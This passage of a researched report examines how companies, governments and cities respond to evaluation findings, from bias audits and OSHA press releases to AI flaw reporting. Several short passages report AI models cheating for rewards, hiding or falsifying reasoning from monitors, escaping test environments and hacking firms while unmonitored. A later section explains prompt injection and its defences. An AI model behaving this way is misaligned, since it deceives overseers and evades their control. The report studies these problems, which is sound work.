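Most of the ethics staff found product teams friendly, but the staff had no authority to require a change before launch and had to persuade people one at a time. One, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, worked out who had the most influence on a team before presenting any results to it. Another, whom they call Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help make a better product instead. Her tactic makes sense in light of Chappidi and Singh's later survey, in which technical problems contributed to far more abandoned projects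 than ethical concerns did. Relying on persuasion also meant that one team might fix a fault that another left alone, depending on who worked there.

Financial incentives drove some requests for more evidence. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving its platform alone would lose it more money than slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company favoured whatever increased engagement. The company's incentives had set this standard of proof, under which harm to users mattered only if it cost the company more than prevention would. The case can look like one of ambiguous evidence because the evidence convinced nobody.

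Product teams may also have overestimated the drawbacks of acting. They often feared that fairness changes would make a model less accurate, but Dave said this didn't happen in practice. He had an interest in saying so, though a company could easily check his claim.

Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company to see how others regarded the ethics staff, and his account showed the clearest disagreement between staff and management. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. It is unclear from the interview whether those findings hadn't reached him or he didn't think they counted.

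Rakova and colleagues' interviewees most often said that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica's journalists found out. Publishing a finding about one company may therefore help staff at another press for action, an effect that re-testing the first company's product would not detect. Internal findings could also prompt action without press coverage. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model headed for deployment, and their results led the organisation to set up a full-time team.

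Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This figure doesn't show what share of recommendations go unimplemented, because an auditor whose clients implemented 49 of 50 recommendations would still be among the 80%.

People who raised a problem could put themselves at risk. Dave left one company because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if a fault surfaced around a launch, and he had no protection. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had also left their organisations within about a year, though the paper doesn't give their reasons. When such people leave, their connections are lost, and there may be nobody to take the next finding to the right manager. A workshop that Rakova and colleagues held produced a more formal remedy, which was to give people at several levels of an organisation the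 power to veto a project.

### Staff and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Models were getting better at earning rewards by cheating, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or falsified it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

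Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The first complaint is about incentives, since an executive may understand an evaluation finding and still put profit first, while the second is about executives not understanding it.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and had delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could improve security.

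Staff and management seem to agree on much of this. Neither company denied that its strongest models were hard to control, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The models were also still unreleased. The employees feared a decision that executives hadn't yet made, so their testimony is weak evidence that the companies had ignored a finding. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only two months earlier. But the companies' replies are mostly promises, and insiders may have good reason to doubt them. The testimony comes from two dozen anonymous people, some possibly outside the companies, so it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

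A company that holds back a release can still use the model itself. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan is an outsider and didn't tie the complaint to a specific incident, but the companies have confirmed part of it. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic said its models had been running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies.

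Developers sometimes act on findings about internal use. In late September OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped another test environment, and it paused training for the second time in three months. That response would not appear in a record of product launches.

Outside testers have also complained of having too little time with new models. Limited time can make findings harder to produce and easier to discount, as with Apollo's inconclusive three-day test of GPT-6 Astra.

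### Companies that don't trust their own tests

Companies that deploy AI agents have a different problem, which is that their tests often miss failures. The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 organisations with at least 100 employees for *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). Half said that, in the past year, an agent or other language-model feature they deployed had passed their own tests and then failed in front of a customer. A quarter said this had happened more than once. VentureBeat's full results show that 8% of the sample ran no tests before deployment, so the share with at least one such failure is about 54% among organisations that did test.

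Only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated tests, and the most common complaint, from 29%, was that results matched real outcomes poorly. This supports the ambiguity explanation, since a manager who has seen a good score precede a failure has reason to doubt the next score. But like Barnett and Thiergart's arguments about the limits of tests, it is a reason to doubt passes rather than failures.

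Despite their distrust, 34% of the firms already let low-risk agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, and another 33% were working towards it. A firm can doubt a test in general and still rely on it where a mistake would do little damage, so this need not be the paradox VentureBeat calls it. More firms planned their largest spending increase for human review (26%) than for automated testing (16%).

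About half of the organisations checked only whether a deployed agent was running, and 23% automatically checked whether its answers were right. An agent that gives wrong answers still passes the first check, so the firm may learn of the fault only when a customer complains.

A follow-up in July covered 108 companies. In a briefing on the results, Renascence reports that 49% had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail, and that trust in automated tests had risen from 5% to 13%, or from roughly 8 firms in June to 14 in July. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, firms that had experienced such a failure trusted the tests less but were moving faster to remove people from deployment decisions.

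Firms that use agents most have more chances to see one fail and more to gain from automating the checks. This could explain the pattern, so the pattern does not show that failure makes firms careless. The firms also chose to take part, and 38% of the June respondents had the final say over their organisation's AI purchases, so many were reporting on their own choices. If that affected their answers, they probably under-reported failures.

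### What US agencies said about Grok

The US government's purchase of xAI's Grok left an unusually full record of internal warnings, which at first seem to have worked. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly because Grok had weak safeguards and xAI had done too little red-teaming. In November 2024 a classified National Security Agency (NSA) review found security concerns with Grok that other models didn't raise, which deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using it. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the decisions.

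The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, took longer to decide. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and a planned GSA deal fell through. FedScoop notes that two sources told Wired they believed the posts were the reason. In its own statement, GSA referred to a "careful balance of speed and rigor". Soon afterwards, GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the purchasing list, according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*. In *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, Engadget found no clear reason for the change.

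Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI's Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal* reports that GSA's safety team had reviewed Grok 4 and found it suitable under the agency's guidelines. GSA then announced an 18-month agreement on 25 September (GSA, 2025). But a team that knows the White House wants a product approved isn't reviewing it under neutral conditions. Even while offering Grok to other agencies, GSA left it off USAi, its own platform for trying out different models, because it was still testing the chatbot's safety, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*.

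By February 2026 a GSA team had sent senior officials a much more critical report, which described "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" that went beyond rare cases. According to Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, the agency considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. GSA's head, Ed Forst, took the concerns to the White House, whose chief of staff called xAI. The company said it had a separate platform for government and was working on fixes. Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings* summarises this account from *The Times*.

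The finding had reached the top of the agency and the White House, so lack of attention can't explain what followed. Ambiguity may explain some of it. "Unguarded configurations" presumably means set-ups without extra filters around the model, and a model that fails without filters can still be acceptable with them. Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of purchasing, told the *Journal* that the agency had followed its procedures and was determined to keep Grok "on schedule". "Schedule" here is probably GSA's name for its purchasing list, not a timetable. He could cite the favourable review, although the later report supported his critics.

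The Pentagon's responsible-AI team had also sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government standards. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His public post was milder, praising his team and mentioning "impossible situations". The Pentagon's spokesman said the department was excited to have xAI on board. The unnamed sources may have reported what Johnson couldn't say in public, or read their own views into his departure.

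The same month, the Pentagon agreed to let Grok into classified systems. It had a strong reason to want an alternative to Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and xAI had accepted that condition. Rejecting Grok because of the warnings would have weakened the Pentagon's position in that dispute. In March, US senator Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask whether he had required xAI to fix the faults that GSA and the NSA had found, and what tests the department had run.

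On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official saying the department was "moving at wartime speed" and wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. Both models were cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns the security of the systems that hold the data, whereas GSA's report was about how easily someone could manipulate the model.

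Civilian agencies used Grok much less. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* counted more than 400 federal uses of AI in 2025 that named a supplier. Only three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's models. xAI also lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs because, according to one person, the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements. Several agencies had cut back their daily use and kept Grok mainly for playing the enemy in war games, where bad behaviour is useful.

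The safety reviews may have contributed to this, but there are other explanations. A Pentagon source told Reuters that Grok was "just not the best model out there", and GSA's agreement covered only the last three months of 2025. The count also excludes the Pentagon, where the objections were strongest and the largest deployment followed.

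## Experiments and field data on which reports get a response

The Pentagon put Grok on its platform even though a critical report on the chatbot had reached the White House. Nobody can say whether a shorter, blunter or public report would have changed that decision, because officials saw only one version. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly giving similar people different information and comparing what they do next. Few of these experiments concern AI, and most of the useful evidence comes from town halls, factories and restaurants. It also matters whether the researchers measured interest or action, since a politician can click on a link without changing a policy.

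### Stories and expert information for US legislators

In the experiment closest to this subject, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly varied whether an email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and whether it presented AI as a contest over technology or as an ethical problem. Every email invited the recipient to a webinar, and the researchers recorded who clicked on the links, registered or attended.

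Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the background email, and a story raised it by 34%. The researchers call the two formats equally effective because the figures are so close. Both increases are relative, so if 5% of offices had responded to the background email, about 6.4% would have responded to the expert information and 6.7% to the story.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error. Legislators of both parties engaged with ethics as readily as with economics. This is a little surprising after the interviews with ethics staff at technology companies, one of whom rarely said "fairness" to product teams. But legislators lose nothing by reading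 about fairness, whereas it might force a product manager to delay a launch.

The experiment measured interest and didn't track whether anyone went on to sponsor a bill. The comparison email contained almost nothing about AI, so the result mainly shows that an email with some substance gets more engagement than an introduction. Still, it suggests that an evaluator can open a report with a case history without putting off readers who want evidence. Engagement was higher in well-staffed legislatures, but Schiff and Schiff acknowledge that the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most.

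The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring action in an experiment unrelated to AI, which he described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. While working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills, then met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills picked at random. This let him compare each legislator's support for those four bills with their support for the other 12. The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill. Cosponsoring is a public commitment, though a legislator gives up much less by cosponsoring than a company does by withdrawing a product.

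### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with Brazilian municipalities, again outside AI. In the first, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would help in their own area. The researchers offered them the result of a real study in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and more for a study with a large sample.

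Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimate towards it. About a quarter didn't move at all, but on average the officials didn't dismiss results that contradicted what they already thought. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that readers of an AI evaluation will see only what they already believed. However, these officials hadn't staked anything on the programme, unlike a developer reading a bad result about its own model.

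The second experiment measured whether municipalities acted on research findings. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter went through the trials showing that such letters work and handed out a printed summary. The researchers asked municipal staff 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were sending them. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points.

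Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect across everyone invited was about 4 points (10 × 0.379). That is a respectable effect for one short talk, and it is a better guide than the 10-point figure for an evaluator who can send out a finding but can't make anyone read it.

It is less clear why the talk worked. Some mayors may not have known about reminder letters, though a third of municipalities already used them. The session didn't increase the use of financial incentives for paying on time, which it should have done if it worked by drawing mayors' attention to tax collection. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation with no research behind it might have had the same effect.

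Reminder letters are cheap and easy to send, and they bring in money, so B in the decision model (what the organisation loses by acting) is close to zero or even negative. The mayors lacked only the information, so supplying it was enough to get some of them to act. An organisation that acts on an evaluation finding about an AI system usually has to give something up.

### US cities that didn't use their own trials

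Organisations can fail to make even cheap changes when they have all the information they need. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests small changes to official letters and emails. A typical trial compared the usual notice about an unpaid traffic fine with a plainer one. City staff helped design the trials and afterwards received a short report and a presentation of the results.

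The cities went on to use the new wording in 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference.

| Feature of the trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New version did worse | 25% |
| New version did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| New version did significantly better | 30% |
| Effect in the smallest third | 17% |
| Effect in the largest third | 38% |
| City's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
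| City's contact was still there | 33% |
| Trial created a new letter or email | 12% |
| Trial changed a letter or email that the city already sent | 67% |

*Follow-up of 73 trials. The difference between small and large effects is not statistically significant.*

The last two rows show that cities adopted the new version of a letter in 14 of 21 trials when they were already sending one, but in only 6 of 52 when the letter had been created for the trial. Academics and staff of such teams had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55.

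DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. A city that already sends a monthly notice only has to edit a template, whereas a letter created for a trial ends with the trial unless someone decides to continue it and finds the staff. After trials of new letters, the cities mostly sent nothing. Printing costs don't explain the gap, because it was similar for emails and online messages. It also appeared within the same city, which rules out differences between well-run and badly run cities. The cities didn't choose at random which trials would use an existing letter, so other differences between the trials may have contributed. DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed the Brazilian data, but a similar caveat applies.

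Inattention and ambiguity explain little here. Years later, staff who said they remembered a trial's result were right in 14 of 15 cases. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful wording, the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top, and reminders and stronger evidence at the bottom. Because the cities didn't adopt more of the versions that worked, they got only about a third of the improvement available to them.

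An AI finding is likely to face the same obstacle. If the remedy fits into something the developer already does, such as a scheduled retraining or a filter update, somebody already has the job of making that kind of change. OpenAI could rewrite GPT-4o's standing instructions in a night because those instructions already existed. If the remedy is a new monitoring team, someone has to get a budget for it first. This is an extrapolation from letters about parking fines, but evaluators can still use it by asking, before they design a test, which existing process the result would feed into.

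### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The mayors and the cities received mostly good news in private, whereas a critical audit publicly reports bad news about a named organisation. The best evidence on the effects of such publicity comes from workplace safety. In May 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace more than $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, but didn't announce the rule.

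*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory with a $39,000 fine is probably much like one with a $41,000 fine, except that the second is more likely to appear in the local paper. Johnson looked at what happened to other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), sets out the arithmetic. A fine just over the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points, and neighbouring workplaces then averaged 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections. Because only about a quarter of the fines near the cutoff led to an extra press release, the estimated effect of each extra release is 0.45 / 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations. That is a 73% fall from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36. Serious accidents also became less common. Workplaces in other industries didn't change,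 and Johnson found no effect when repeating the analysis with made-up cutoffs.

The published version of *Regulation by Shaming* estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft estimated 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 km. Johnson's (2022) slides on the paper show that the effect weakened with distance but extended to about 50 km. Because the total depends heavily on how wide an area one counts, the direction of the result is much more reliable than the exact number.

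These effects were on workplaces that OSHA had *not* named. The named ones seem to have improved too, but the sample was small, and Johnson treats this as only suggestive. An auditor who re-tested only the organisations in the original report could therefore miss most of the benefit. The face-recognition record is less encouraging about unnamed organisations, since Amazon and Kairos still had large accuracy gaps months after Gender Shades named three of their competitors.

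The effect of publicity also depended on whether someone could use it to put pressure on the company. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that compliance improved where trade unions were strong and not where they were weak, probably because workers with bargaining power could use a news story to make demands. Customers can also apply pressure. A week after OSHA publicised violations at a maker of flavourings, Starbucks stopped buying from it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy's *One press release OSHA violations yields compliance equal 210 inspections*. The same article reports that a former OSHA director recalled company lawyers saying their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

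In the decision model, a press release raises f, the organisation's share of the harm, only if workers, customers or regulators can penalise the organisation. A large business customer can penalise an AI developer more easily than a person using a free chatbot can. OSHA had a further advantage because its inspectors had found breaches of written legal standards, which are harder to dispute than the results of an outside researcher's test of a chatbot.

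### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years without most customers seeing the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window. The change was quick enough to provide a useful before-and-after test of a simple public grade.

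Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants to study the effect of hygiene grade cards. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, which suggests that kitchens had really become cleaner. These results reflect what restaurants and customers did, not just the interest they expressed.

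The hospital result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had suffered a large salmonella outbreak before the grades came in, and admissions were already falling from that peak. When the researchers applied the original method to neighbouring counties that hadn't introduced grades, they found the same "effect". In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene there too. That could be true, but comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours can't distinguish a benefit that spread to all of them from no benefit.

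Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue, so those findings stand. But the hospital data were important to the original argument because they were meant to rule out the possibility that inspectors had merely become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Without them, higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. Elsewhere, *Fudging the Nudge* drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that differences between inspectors made New York's grades unreliable.

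Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the hospital finding appeared, and officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce its system. An easily quoted number helped to produce new rules, yet nobody re-examined its validity for 16 years. This is a reason not to judge a report format only by how much action follows.

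Customers do seem to use grades when they see them at the right moment. Dai and Luca (2018), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, studied what happened when the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. The drop measures customers' interest and doesn't show whether the low-scoring restaurants improved their hygiene.

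A grade for an AI system would differ from a restaurant hygiene grade in two ways. A diner put off by a C can eat next door, but a hospital can't switch sepsis models between patients. A dirty kitchen is also a problem for everyone who eats there, while a model's risks vary between deployers, so a single grade could overstate the risk of one use and understate the risk of another.

### Private notice with a deadline

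Press releases and grades make a fault public whether or not anyone has fixed it. Coordinated disclosure gives the maker a chance to fix the fault before the public learns about it.

1. The finder writes up the flaw in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.
2. She sends the report privately to the maker. If several makers share the flaw, she can ask a coordinator to contact them all, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
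3. The maker reproduces the flaw, decides how serious it is and gives it to the right team. Security staff call this triage.
4. The two sides agree on a publication date, or the finder sets one.
5. The maker writes a fix, tests it and sends it to users.
6. The finder publishes the details once users have had the fix, or when the deadline passes without one.

Before the deadline, few people know about the flaw, and the maker can put off fixing it. Afterwards, attackers can exploit it, and customers will know that the maker left it open. In the decision model, f jumps on a date the maker knows in advance. The private period also keeps B down, because the maker doesn't have to choose between rushing a patch and withdrawing the product.

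Field data from software support this. In *An empirical analysis of software vendors' patch release behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that once a flaw became public, the software's vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study shows the effect of publication, and a deadline works by threatening publication. But the study wasn't randomised, so the flaws that became public may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

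Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. In 2021 makers took 52 days on average, compared with about 80 three years earlier. These figures show that 90 days is usually enough time. They don't prove that deadlines work, though people often cite figures like these as proof. Makers had the same 90 days in both periods, so the deadline alone can't explain why they got faster, and there is no comparison group of makers who received similar reports with no deadline.

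### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI developers have borrowed parts of this procedure, with uneven results. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. It concludes that AI is decades behind software in flaw reporting.

The first obstacle is finding somewhere to send the report. Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT. Some post their discoveries on social media instead. Three of the four developers' forms in the comparison accepted only reports of "vulnerabilities", a term from computer security, so a researcher who has measured racial bias may find no obvious form to fill in. Only three of the 12 systems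 let people report anonymously, which could matter to an employee or anyone who fears legal trouble.

Triage is also harder. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has 53. Shorter forms attract more reports but give the recipient less to work with. Developers said they needed to know which version of a model was at fault and whether the finder had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. Only CERT's and Google's forms include a question about whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to deal with first.

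Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn five companies may have to fill in five different forms, and if she gives up after one, the other four may never learn of the flaw.

FLARE-AI, a proposed remedy, is a free form that creates one standard report and sends it to the developers, security bodies and databases the finder selects. It has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. It first asks whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. The form accepts every kind of flaw, including those that involve no attacker, as Longpre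 and others proposed in 2025.

Nobody has yet tested whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer wording, but these trials did not measure its effects. Several organisations have promised to connect FLARE-AI to their own systems. The comparison of the 12 existing systems covered their forms and stated policies, not what happened to the reports, so it doesn't show how often developers replied or fixed anything. That would be the most useful missing number in this area, because without it a developer with a well-designed form can look better than one that answers its reports.

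The experience of the US cities suggests that the form, even if it gets every finding to the right team, will help most where that team already has a routine for making the change. Large developers have security teams that routinely handle reported flaws, but fewer may have an equivalent for a report that a model gives worse medical advice to women.

AI flaws can be quicker to repair than ordinary software flaws, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can change it for everybody at once, without waiting for users to install anything. This does not apply to open-weight models. But it is often less clear when an AI repair is finished. A programmer can usually show that a particular software flaw has gone. If retraining reduces a harmful answer from 5% of conversations to 1%, the finder may say the flaw is still there while the developer says it has dealt with it. A deadline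 is hard to enforce unless the two sides have agreed what counts as fixed. Longpre and colleagues note that even deciding what counts as a flaw involves a choice about how an AI system ought to behave.

### Prompt injection: many reports and no complete fix

Prompt injection, or attack by hidden instructions, is the hardest case for this approach. Researchers have reported it many times in many products, and developers take it seriously but still have no complete fix. A language model receives both its user's request and the web page or email it is working on as text. Developers can train it to ignore instructions in the page or email, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

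A developer can fix the specific example in a report and close the report, and the finder can then publish it on schedule. Both will have followed the procedure, but a slightly different example may work the next day. The number of closed reports is therefore a poor measure of how exposed users are.

Percentages can also mislead here, because a small failure rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If a new defence stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the remaining 1% were instead an accidental fault that users seldom ran into, most people would call the defence a good repair.

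The 90-day deadline also puts much less pressure on AI developers. It works on software makers because they can avoid embarrassment by finishing the fix in time, but no AI developer can fix this problem in 90 days. Keeping the general problem private doesn't protect anybody either, since it has been public knowledge for years. Sorting the reports is also awkward. Google divides attacks through prompts into four categories, accepts three of them in its programme for AI vulnerabilities, and has a separate channel for complaints about content.

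Restricting a system is often better than trying to repair it. A company can let an assistant read email but require a person's approval before it sends any, or keep it away from payment details while it browses the web. These restrictions limit what a successful attack can do, so in the decision model they lower H (the size of the harm) but not p (the chance of it). With H at 1,000 and f at 1, the 15.5% chance of harm calculated from two independent findings gives an expected loss of 155, more than the 100 that the organisation would lose by withholding the system. If restrictions cut H to 100, the expected loss falls to 15.5, and using the system becomes reasonable even though the flaw remains.

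Deployers can make this change without waiting for the developer, but they have a reason not to, because an agent that must keep asking permission saves less time. Although this is also untested, a report on prompt injection would probably be more useful to deployers if it stated what an attacker could do with the system's current permissions and which permission to remove.

### Recommendations, and how the formats compare

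Several people have proposed that evaluators say what they think a developer should do. Leicht, for example, wants a release recommendation with every set of results. The idea is sensible, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. The Brazilian session combined a recommendation with research, so it can't show what effect either would have had alone. Each successful trial in the US cities came with an obvious recommendation to keep using the version that worked, but the cities usually didn't. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic then made a repair that it might have made anyway.

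It would not be difficult to test fairly whether a specific recommendation makes deployers more likely to act on a report. An evaluator with a finding that affects several hundred deployers could send them all the same report, add a recommendation to a random half of the copies, and check six months later who had changed their settings. Until someone does this, the evidence for each format is as follows.

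| Format | Strength of evidence | Response it produced | Distance from AI deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an organisation, alone or in a comparison | Strong for the effect of OSHA's press releases on similar workplaces nearby; only suggestive for the named ones | Repair | Far: inspectors applied legal standards, and the effect depended on unions. Gender Shades is much closer but had no proper comparison group |
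| Simple grade | Fairly good for restaurants' scores and revenue; disputed for health | Higher scores, which may reflect repair; new rules in other places | Far: customers can compare restaurants and switch easily |
| Story | Strong for interest, from a randomised experiment; none for action | Clicks and webinar attendance | Close in subject, but legislators had no product to change |
| Briefing on research findings | Strong, from a randomised experiment with mayors | Adoption of a cheap policy | Far: the policy brought in money and required little work |
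| Private notice with a deadline | Fairly good for publication speeding up software patches; weaker for deadlines themselves | Repair | Close for security flaws; far for bias, and for flaws with no complete fix |
| One report sent to many recipients (FLARE-AI) | Proposed; effect on repairs not tested | None measured | Very close: its designers built it for AI flaws |
| Explicit recommendation | Proposed; not tested separately from the evidence behind it | Unknown | Close: evaluators could add one to any report |

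## Rules that require publication compared with rules that require action

A recommendation leaves the decision with whoever reads the report, and so does a law unless it states what must follow a bad result. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, forbids employers to screen applicants with an automated tool unless someone has audited the tool for bias in the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. It doesn't state what the employer must do if the results are bad.

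### Audits with no pass mark

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.7. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 can post the figure and keep using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action on the results. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a different agency handles complaints under them.

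The law relies on applicants to avoid employers with unfair tools, and on the threat of discrimination claims. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 to see what applicants could find out, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices meant to warn applicants about a tool. None of the reports contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

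The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer needs an audit if it counts a CV score for 40% of the decision and two other criteria for 30% each, but not if it counts all three equally. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it didn't. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The law therefore changed at least one deployment decision, but through its requirements rather than through a finding.

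The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

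An employer can save money by withholding an audit. The highest fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year. Suppose the city catches one in ten employers that withhold an audit. The expected fine is then at most about $55,000. Publishing has a higher expected cost if it raises the employer's chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case by six percentage points. These probabilities are invented, but Wright and colleagues think lawyers may be giving similar advice.

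A larger collection of audits contained more bad results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is partly consistent with the earlier study, in which 2.3% of ratios were low, because each audit contains many ratios. If each audit had 20 ratios and 2.3% of all ratios were low, 38% of audits would have at least one low ratio by chance alone.

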